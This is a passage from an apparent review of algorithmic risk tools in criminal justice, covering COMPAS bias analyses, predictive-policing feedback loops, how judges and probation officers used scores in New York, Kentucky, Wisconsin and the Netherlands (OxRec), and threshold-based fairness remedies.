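By these methods, Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people. The article says that it controls for criminal history, but its table of variables lists such things as sex, year of birth, marital status, language and custody status, and contains no earlier arrests or current charge. ProPublica's regression did include earlier offences. Without controls for criminal history, the 12% to 19% difference mixes any effect of race with the effect of a longer record, so it cannot count as a causal estimate.

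To test for amplification, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the file. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk by COMPAS, and 2.66 times as likely to be rated high risk by the regression. However, the regression learned to predict the COMPAS rating, not arrests, so it is a rough imitation of COMPAS. The test shows that this imitation had a wider racial gap than the original, but not that COMPAS widened a gap in the arrest records.

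Such a gap can grow when an agency sets a threshold that turns probabilities into labels. Suppose COMPAS rates 55% of one group and 25% of another as high risk, and a model trained to imitate it is given only each person's group. The model will learn probabilities of 55% and 25%, which preserves the 30-point gap. If it has to answer yes or no, its most accurate answer is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which widens the gap to 100 points. Khern-am-nuai had earlier found a similar effect in American mortgage applications from 2019, where a model trained on lenders' decisions increased the racial bias in those decisions by 13%. That is better evidence of amplification, because the model learned from the human decisions it would replace.

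A fairer rule can look less accurate when accuracy is measured by biased arrest records. Suppose officials in Riverside and Hillside can flag 1,000 people. If they take the highest scores, all 1,000 come from Riverside, and police later arrest 340 of them. If they instead flag 500 people from each district, all with an earlier arrest, police later arrest 255. But 680 of those flagged go on to offend under either rule, so the apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from the bias in the arrests.

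The article's own fairer model does little to support the idea. It was required to rate Black people and others as high risk at about the same rate, and it did so by flagging almost nobody: 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others, compared with 218 and 82 for the ordinary model. Of the 441 people who reoffended according to the records, it missed 421, while the ordinary model missed 231. These misses are easy to overlook because the article's tables count a low-risk rating as a "positive". A second model, which was required to bring the error rates closer together, was less extreme but still missed 261 reoffenders, compared with 151 for its ordinary counterpart.

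Whether those misses do real harm depends on how often each group offends. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and add in a note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. If such data do not exist, equal offending rates are also unproven. Rates of drug use look about equal. For violent crime, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which victims described offenders whose racial make-up was roughly the same as that of the people police arrested.

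The article also cites research that found no racial difference in violent crime after adjusting for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood. There could still be a difference before adjustment if Black people are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods, and an accurate score would reflect it. The score would then carry forward the effects of poverty, which is Mayson's objection, but its estimate of the risk would still be correct.

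If Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate, police would have to have caught Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones to produce Barenstein's corrected Broward rates. The drug figures make a ratio of that size believable, but the figures for assault and robbery count against it. COMPAS's general scale counts new offences of every kind, so whether the ratio is plausible overall depends on the mix of crimes behind the arrests. Some correction may well be justified, but forcing equal ratings assumes the largest correction, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect.

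### Predictions that shape the next records

A model's predictions can also change the data it learns from next. Researchers have studied these feedback loops mainly in predictive policing, where software tells police which places to patrol. The best-known program, PredPol, treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. Its predicted rate for a place is

background rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

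where θ sets how many further crimes each crime sets off and ω how quickly the effect fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. The estimated users were spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to the places already over-represented in the records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

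They then simulated a loop in which, each day in 2011, police went where the algorithm sent them and found 20% more crime there than the records showed, and those extra crimes went into the next day's calculation. The predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for everywhere else. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop is possible but not how strong it would be in practice.

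### A loop worked by hand

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime in district A or district B. Every morning an officer draws a ball, goes to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but past records give A six balls and B four. A few days might go like this:

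| Day | Officer goes to | Crime discovered? | A balls | B balls | Chance of A the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | A | No | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 8 | 5 | 62% |

Averaged over all possible draws, the chance of going to A stays at exactly 60%. After one discovered crime, for instance, it is 60% × 7/11 + 40% × 6/11 = 60%. The officer never learns that the districts are the same. In any single run, the chance drifts and then settles at a value that depends on the old records and the luck of the first few weeks.

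The urn exaggerates even a slight difference in crime rates. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in B and a 10% chance in A, the officer eventually goes only to B. This happens because the new records always favour B a little more than the old ones did. B supplies 52.4% of the new balls when it gets half the visits, 62.3% when it gets 60%, and 90.8% when it gets 90%.

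The outcome in the proof can take a very long time to arrive, and at those crime rates no police force would last long enough to reach it. Under these rules, A's pile grows roughly as the 10/11th power of B's. If the districts start level, B's pile must grow to about 31 billion times its original size before B gets 90% of the visits.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and when the model drops older records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn model with figures from Oakland, starting with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the next, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. If patrols had followed estimated drug use, 56.7% of them would have gone to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, that area's share in the model was moving towards 100%.

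Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they do not depend on an officer being nearby. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's long-run formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely, although in this example the reports remove most of it. As a repair, they suggest discarding more of the discovered crimes from the districts that officers visit most.

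This relies on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and others, based on Bogotá, in which victims in some districts reported a smaller share of the crimes against them. The models predicted fewer hot spots in those districts, however much crime they had.

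Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with the older practice of sending officers where past crime was highest. Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse over a longer period. When the simulation started with all crime records from 2018 and 2019, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop strengthens whatever pattern is in the first records, and Baltimore's pattern differed from Oakland's.

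### What the Los Angeles experiment found

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by telling Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This only partly answers PredPol's objection, since a drug crime rarely has a victim who calls the police. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not use any predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force.

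*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

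| | Analyst's days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Share of those arrested who were Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Share who were Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Share of those arrested in the boxes who were Black | 49% | 56% |

(The totals count Black, Latino and white people only, and adjust for an unequal number of days in one division.)

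The racial make-up of arrests hardly changed across the divisions, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to the algorithm finding places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were the same or lower on days when it was used. The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly either, but there were too few arrests for a strong test. A rough 95% interval for the change in the Black share runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 17.

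The experiment could not detect a feedback loop of the kind in the simulations. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same streets, so any crime that officers recorded because of the algorithm could also influence the analysts' later maps. A slow build-up would therefore have affected both columns of the table. Semsar and colleagues make the related point that the analysis did not cover where police concentrated after long use of the algorithm.

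It also could not show that the arrests were fair to begin with. If analysts already sent officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would look no worse. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The Markup describes the researchers as PredPol's founders, so they had an interest in the result, but they did not overstate it and warn that it might not hold for a system that used arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

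COMPAS uses personal information and criminal records, so the reassuring evidence from Los Angeles does not apply to it. The closest evidence on predictions about people rather than places comes from Chicago, where police kept a "heat list" of people an algorithm predicted would be involved in violence. Lum and Isaac report that a police commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him against committing crimes. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, officers allegedly treated the list as an informal list of suspects, and it predicted arrest but not involvement in gun violence.

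A COMPAS score could feed back in a similar way. A high score can lead to closer supervision, and an officer who sees someone every week will notice more missed appointments than one who sees them every three months. Those go on the person's record as noncompliance, which is one of the five inputs to Northpointe's violence formula when the next score is calculated. A platform's risk score could also feed back if moderators looked harder at the accounts it flagged.

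## Are decisions fairer when officials use the scores?

Judges without a risk score still have to predict who will reoffend, and their predictions can also be biased. Whether a tool like COMPAS makes decisions fairer depends on how well people predict without it and how officials respond to it.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, which gave sex, age, current charge, and the number of adult and juvenile offences, and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as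 well as COMPAS. The participants were hardly fairer than the tool, because they also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Farič and Bratko used these participants' predictions for comparison.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) argued that the design had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained little except strong predictors, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues recruited 645 people on the same website, varied all three conditions, and asked for a probability on a 30-point scale instead of a yes or no. Besides the Broward file, they used records from two other states, where staff had used a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Those records let them add ten more facts about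 each person's life, such as their work, education and drinking.

The share of correct predictions in the Broward data was:

| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants told after each answer if they were right | 64% | 83% |
| Participants not told | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

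The first column confirms Dressel and Farid's result, which barely changes without feedback. People did much worse in the second column because they overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. But COMPAS did no better there than a rule that flags nobody, so its 89% accuracy is little evidence of skill.

The ranking results are more informative. In one of the LSI-R files, Lin and colleagues looked at the half of the group that each method ranked as riskiest. When participants had the ten extra facts, their riskiest half contained 58% of the people who returned to prison, compared with 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and that of the researchers' own model contained 80%. With only the five original facts, people generally did about as well as the tools. The extra information helped the model but not the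 participants, which counts against the idea that a human does better by knowing more about the defendant.

None of the participants was a judge, though. Judges have training and experience, but they rarely learn how their predictions turned out. Their files also contain irrelevant and contradictory material, which Lin and colleagues left out of their study.

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

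*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared real judges with an algorithm trained on bail cases from New York City. The law there allowed judges to consider only pretrial risk, not, for instance, how much punishment a defendant deserved, so a decision to jail someone was close to a prediction of that risk.

The obstacle was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. To deal with this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges' defendants were alike on average. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had jailed them. That leaves 80 people,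 as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers can compare the two groups' behaviour because everyone in both was released and their later conduct is on record.

The method does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For these defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under several assumptions about what the judges had seen that was not in the file.

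*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, summarises the results published in 2018. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from every level of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people on minor charges and jail low-risk people on serious ones.

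By following the algorithm, the city could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either way, it could also have narrowed racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, so the figures do not measure a fall in violence.

A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges. Such a model copies their usual behaviour without their inconsistency, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' decisions where they went wrong improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended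 on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

The gains are also what a court could achieve by obeying the algorithm, and American courts leave the decision to the judge.

### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law. Bail-setting changed markedly, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for different trends across the state, Stevenson found no change in racial gaps in detention.

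The advice that comes with a score can affect decisions separately from the number. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the official advice if a defendant they release is arrested for violence.

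*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economist on the same state, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with equal scores, and judges override it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. Judges then release 70 Black defendants and 80 white ones. None of the fairness criteria in the COMPAS dispute would detect this gap if an auditor applied them only to the score.

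Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found something similar in felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often departed from its recommendations, and its influence declined over time. These departures tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants. Judges may have been biased or responding to facts missing from the data, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

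Judges also departed from the scores for reasons unrelated to prediction. In Virginia, they were lenient with young defendants, although youth raises the score. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is high-risk but still think a teenager is less to blame. Critics who count every such override as a mistake assume that the sentence should depend only on risk.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the algorithm's advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned people who were riskier in ways the score missed, reoffending would have increased by more than they estimated.

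Some overrides improve decisions. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared each of 62 bail judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look skilled merely for being strict. For example, a judge and the algorithm might each release 70 of 100 defendants. If 14 of the judge's 70 go on to miss court or commit a crime, but only 11 of the algorithm's 70 do, the judge's overrides are making things worse. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, but a minority did better.

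To find out why, Angelova and colleagues collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had other aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, though an out-of-state address hardly predicts misconduct. This suggests that training might help, or that a court could add to the tool a few of the factors the better judges considered. However, the sample of judges was small, and only a small share of them were among the better ones.

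### Trials and pooled evidence

Most studies of scores in use compare a place before and after it adopted a tool. A meta-analysis of 22 such studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found that the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high with a tool as without one, and the odds of reoffending 0.85 times as high. The review calls both reductions small, but the first would cut an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. The results still call for caution because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A state that adopts a risk tool has often decided to jail fewer people anyway, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the whole change to the tool. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found few good studies.

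A randomised trial avoids this problem. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first one in Wisconsin with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score that uses nine factors to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA.

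*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported preliminary results suggesting that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. The score may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes.

In the later analysis of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they made wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions about as often as judges who didn't see it, and this held for each race and sex. The 70% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the PSA influenced judges, because they might have made the same decisions without it.

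A trial of this size can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes, so if the cases were split evenly between the two arms, the trial would probably have missed a true change of three percentage points. The samples of Black and white defendants are each smaller, so the finding on race is even less certain.

The PSA's recommendations may also have been of little help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Imai and others, used the same trial to compare them with the judge's unaided decisions. By Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, the recommendations were wrong more often than the judge, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. This is the opposite of the New York result. The New York model was purpose-built and no court used it, while the PSA is a simple points system, so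 evidence that an algorithm can make better decisions than judges does not show that a particular county's tool does.

These trials measure the judge's decision, which only partly determines who is detained. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, while *Triage Score* (2026) notes that a defendant "released" in one case may stay in jail because of another. That paper uses data from a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to try to improve the instrument.

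### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, but probation officers may. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report on the country's three probation organisations, whose staff advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, for this advice, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

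OxRec uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, earlier violence, work, income, neighbourhood and drug use, to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within one year and within two. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high.

The tool has separate formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, and the probation service's software had swapped them. This overstated the risk of people outside prison and understated the risk of people who had spent at least six months inside. When predicting general reoffending, the software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. The inspectorate found both errors, which dated from 2018, by reading the code.

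The model was a poor fit for the Dutch service even without these errors. Researchers at Oxford had trained it on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also used it on unconvicted suspects. When the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and it overestimated reoffending so much that they lowered everyone's risk estimates. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children.

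The Swedish model also used migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch service left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and the developers had no data on severe mental illness. Nobody retrained the model without these inputs. The software gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low. According to the inspectorate, removing one input properly requires estimating all the other weights again.

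To measure the damage, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through the intended model and the faulty one:

| Risk category from the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), an English version of the inspectorate's press release, said that about a quarter of recommendations misjudged the risk. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time. Both claim more than the simulation found, which was a wrong category for 21% of the possible combinations, not of the people assessed. In a list of every combination, half of the entries have a severe mental illness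 and half are women, which is very different from a probation caseload.

The same problem affects the finding that the faults mostly made risk look too low. Long prison stays and severe mental illness, which both lowered the faulty score, are probably much more common in the list than among real clients. For people outside prison, the swap raised scores, so overestimates may have been more common among real clients than in the table. The simulation also does not compare ethnic groups, so it cannot show whether the errors affected one group more than others.

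Officers were supposed to use OxRec only as a check on their own judgement, but the software displayed the result and then immediately asked for their final assessment. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. In interviews with five officers, the inspectorate heard that OxRec counted as much as the officer's own view and could sometimes settle doubtful cases. Some officers said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could certainly depart from OxRec. Officers' final assessments matched OxRec in 78% of cases. As with the PSA, this does not prove that the tool influenced them, and the inspectorate says it cannot tell what officers would have concluded without it. But the officers' review was the main safeguard against a bad score, and for about seven years it did not reveal that the formulas were the wrong way round.

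The inspectorate also objected to two inputs, neighbourhood score and income, because they can stand in for ethnicity. The law professor Gijs van Dijck had raised the same concern about neighbourhoods in 2020. The probation service replied that the tool had no question about ethnicity, which does not address the objection to proxies. It also said that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate counted this small effect against the service, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepts such proxies only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions.

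The inspectorate had told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The government later told parliament that the service could not have paused the tool earlier because staff first needed new working arrangements (Tweede Kamer, 2026). During the pause, officers assess risk without OxRec and check one another's advice. The service intends to resume using the tool after repairs, and the government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

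Nobody knows whether the errors changed any sentences. The director of the probation service told Dutch television that she could not rule it out but thought it very unlikely. The justice ministry's formal response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says this is impossible to establish because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised without the errors. That is true, but if the service has kept the answers its officers entered, it could still recalculate the scores and count how many real people were in too high or too low a category.

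A member of parliament asked how responsible it was to drop proven risk factors out of fear of discrimination. In the Tweede Kamer (2026) record of 4 March, State Secretary Van Bruggen replied that the service would remove a variable only if it led to an unjustified distinction between people, and that this was still under review for OxRec. Van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic.

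Removing the neighbourhood score would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by the service's own figure of 0 to 2%. The effect of removing income is unknown. A statistical link between either variable and recorded reoffending would not settle whether to use it, because the link may partly reflect where police patrol, as with Riverside and Hillside.

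## Can the gap between groups be reduced, and at what price?

The Dutch dispute over income and neighbourhood was about one remedy, dropping an input. Developers can also adjust the data before training, change the training objective, or keep the model unchanged and move the threshold.

### Three places to intervene

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) corrects the input data before the model is trained. Using bail cases from New York City, it compares Black and white defendants who would behave the same way before trial if released. Suppose that among such defendants the Black ones have 0.5 more felony convictions on average, because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly. The developer subtracts 0.5 from every Black defendant's count, corrects every other input in the same way, and then trains the model. Among defendants who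 would behave the same way, any weighted sum of the corrected inputs gives both groups the same average score.

A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The correction removed that gap and also cut the mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from a separate step, which used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. A model that included this step and could use race, with no fairness requirement, would have been at least as accurate. The method also counts rearrests as misconduct, so it does not correct any bias in arrests.

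A developer can change the training objective to account for the gap between groups as well as error, for example by searching for the most accurate model whose false positive rates differ by no more than five percentage points. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) instead sets a limit on error and searches for the model with the smallest gap within that limit.

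*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes keeping the scores and giving each group its own cut-off. To reach equalized odds exactly, officials may have to draw lots among people near the cut-off.

Adjusting the threshold for each group can work as well as more elaborate methods. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates. However, officials must know each person's group when they decide. The New York correction also requires this, since it makes a subtraction only for Black defendants. A method that changes the training objective can use race during training and ignore it afterwards, which matters where the law restricts the use of race.

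### What separate thresholds do to both error rates

Return to the invented towns of Northtown and Southtown. Each has 100 defendants with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% risk of reoffending, and Southtown has more people at the two higher levels. The court can choose among four rules:

| Rule | People detained | False positive rate, Northtown / Southtown | False negative rate, Northtown / Southtown | Released people who reoffend |
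|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone at 50% or more | 80 | 11% / 39% | 63% / 22% | 34 |
| Raise Southtown's threshold to 80% | 50 | 11% / 13% | 63% / 56% | 52 |
| Lower Northtown's threshold to 40% | 110 | 38% / 39% | 29% / 22% | 22 |
| Separate thresholds with lots, 80 places | 80 | 26% / 25% | 45% / 40% | 37 |

Raising Southtown's threshold nearly equalises the false positive rates. It also brings the false negative rates closer together, but only because the court then misses 56% of Southtown's reoffenders instead of 22%.

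Lowering Northtown's threshold narrows the gaps by about as much. The court then detains 30 more people from Northtown, 18 of whom would not have reoffended, and no defendant in Southtown is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers who enforce equality between groups by default often cause avoidable harm of this kind.

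Under the last rule, the jail keeps its 80 places. In Northtown, the court detains everyone with a risk of 60% or more and 16 of the 30 people at 40%, chosen by lot. In Southtown, it detains everyone at 80% and 14 of the 30 people at 60%. The court therefore jails 16 people with a 40% risk and releases 16 with a 60% risk, so about three more people reoffend.

### Why deleting race does not remove the gap

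Nobody needs separate thresholds if deleting race from the inputs solves the problem. According to Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, all the commonly used criminal justice tools already leave race out. They argue that this fails because other inputs take over its work, which they call a proxy effect. An invented example with one input, an earlier arrest, shows how:

| | No earlier arrest | Earlier arrest |
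|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 75 people, 20% rearrested | 25 people, 30% rearrested |
| Black defendants | 25 people, 30% rearrested | 75 people, 40% rearrested |
| Score from a model without race | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Score with the effect of race taken out | 25% | 35% |

Within each group, people with an earlier arrest have a rearrest rate 10 points higher than people without one. In the model without race, an earlier arrest adds 15 points to the score, because most people who have one are Black and the arrest partly stands in for race. This model's average score is 7.5 points higher for Black people than for white people. Deleting the earlier arrest as well would leave the model with no inputs. A real tool would have very few left if it dropped every input that correlates with race, since nearly all of them do.

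The last row comes from one of the two remedies that Yang and Dobbie propose. The developer trains the model with race as an input, which separates the effect of an arrest from the effect of race, and then gives everyone the same average value for race when calculating scores. The gap falls to 5 points, and the remaining gap is due entirely to the difference in earlier arrests. In the other remedy, the developer estimates the weights from data on white defendants and applies them to everyone. On New York City data, both remedies substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with the commonly used algorithms.

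As predictions of rearrest, the adjusted scores are 5 points too low for Black defendants and 5 points too high for white defendants. The adjustment corrects an error in predicting reoffending if police were quicker to arrest Black defendants, but introduces one if the groups offended at different rates.

Leaving out sex can also hurt women, whom the omission might seem to protect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) notes that criminal risk tools tend to overestimate women's risk, as COMPAS did in Broward County.

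### When using race helps, and when it may be unlawful

Race can also improve a prediction if the same fact indicates different risks for different groups. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, compared three ways of handling race on a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. All three predicted arrest for a violent crime about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72. They found that giving the algorithm access to race could produce better calibration and less unequal error rates than omitting race or blinding the algorithm to its effects. These results might not hold for a real caseload, which is not matched, and in Broward County adding race did not improve the AUC of a model of violent reoffending.

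Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, describe how a tool with separate racial "tracks" might work. In their example, a drug conviction adds one point to a Black defendant's score and two to a white defendant's, because police target Black Americans for drug arrests. If a Black defendant and a white defendant each have two drug convictions and six points from everything else, the white defendant scores 10, which is the threshold for high risk, and the Black defendant scores 8.

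American courts might not allow this. Government decisions that classify people by race normally face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause. Hellman thinks that separate thresholds would probably fail this test but that separate tracks could pass. In her view, separate tracks use race only to determine which other facts count, so its effect on the defendant is remote, as with racial data in the census. Purves and Davis reply that race made the whole difference between the two burglars' results in their example, and that it is hard to imagine a more direct effect. For them, the moral difference is that a higher threshold for Black defendants puts every white defendant at a relative disadvantage from the start, while separate tracks could in principle improve predictions for both groups.

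Developers may also face legal claims whether or not they correct a tool for racial bias. Arnold and colleagues point out that a conventional tool may invite claims of disparate impact, because it gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, while a corrected tool may invite claims of disparate treatment, because it uses race openly. They call the legal status of their own algorithm unclear. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that an algorithm is not neutral even before race is added, because its creators have already chosen what to predict and how.

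### The price in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated what is lost by imposing fairness rules. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and trained a model without race as an input to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Its AUC was 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS. They then imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

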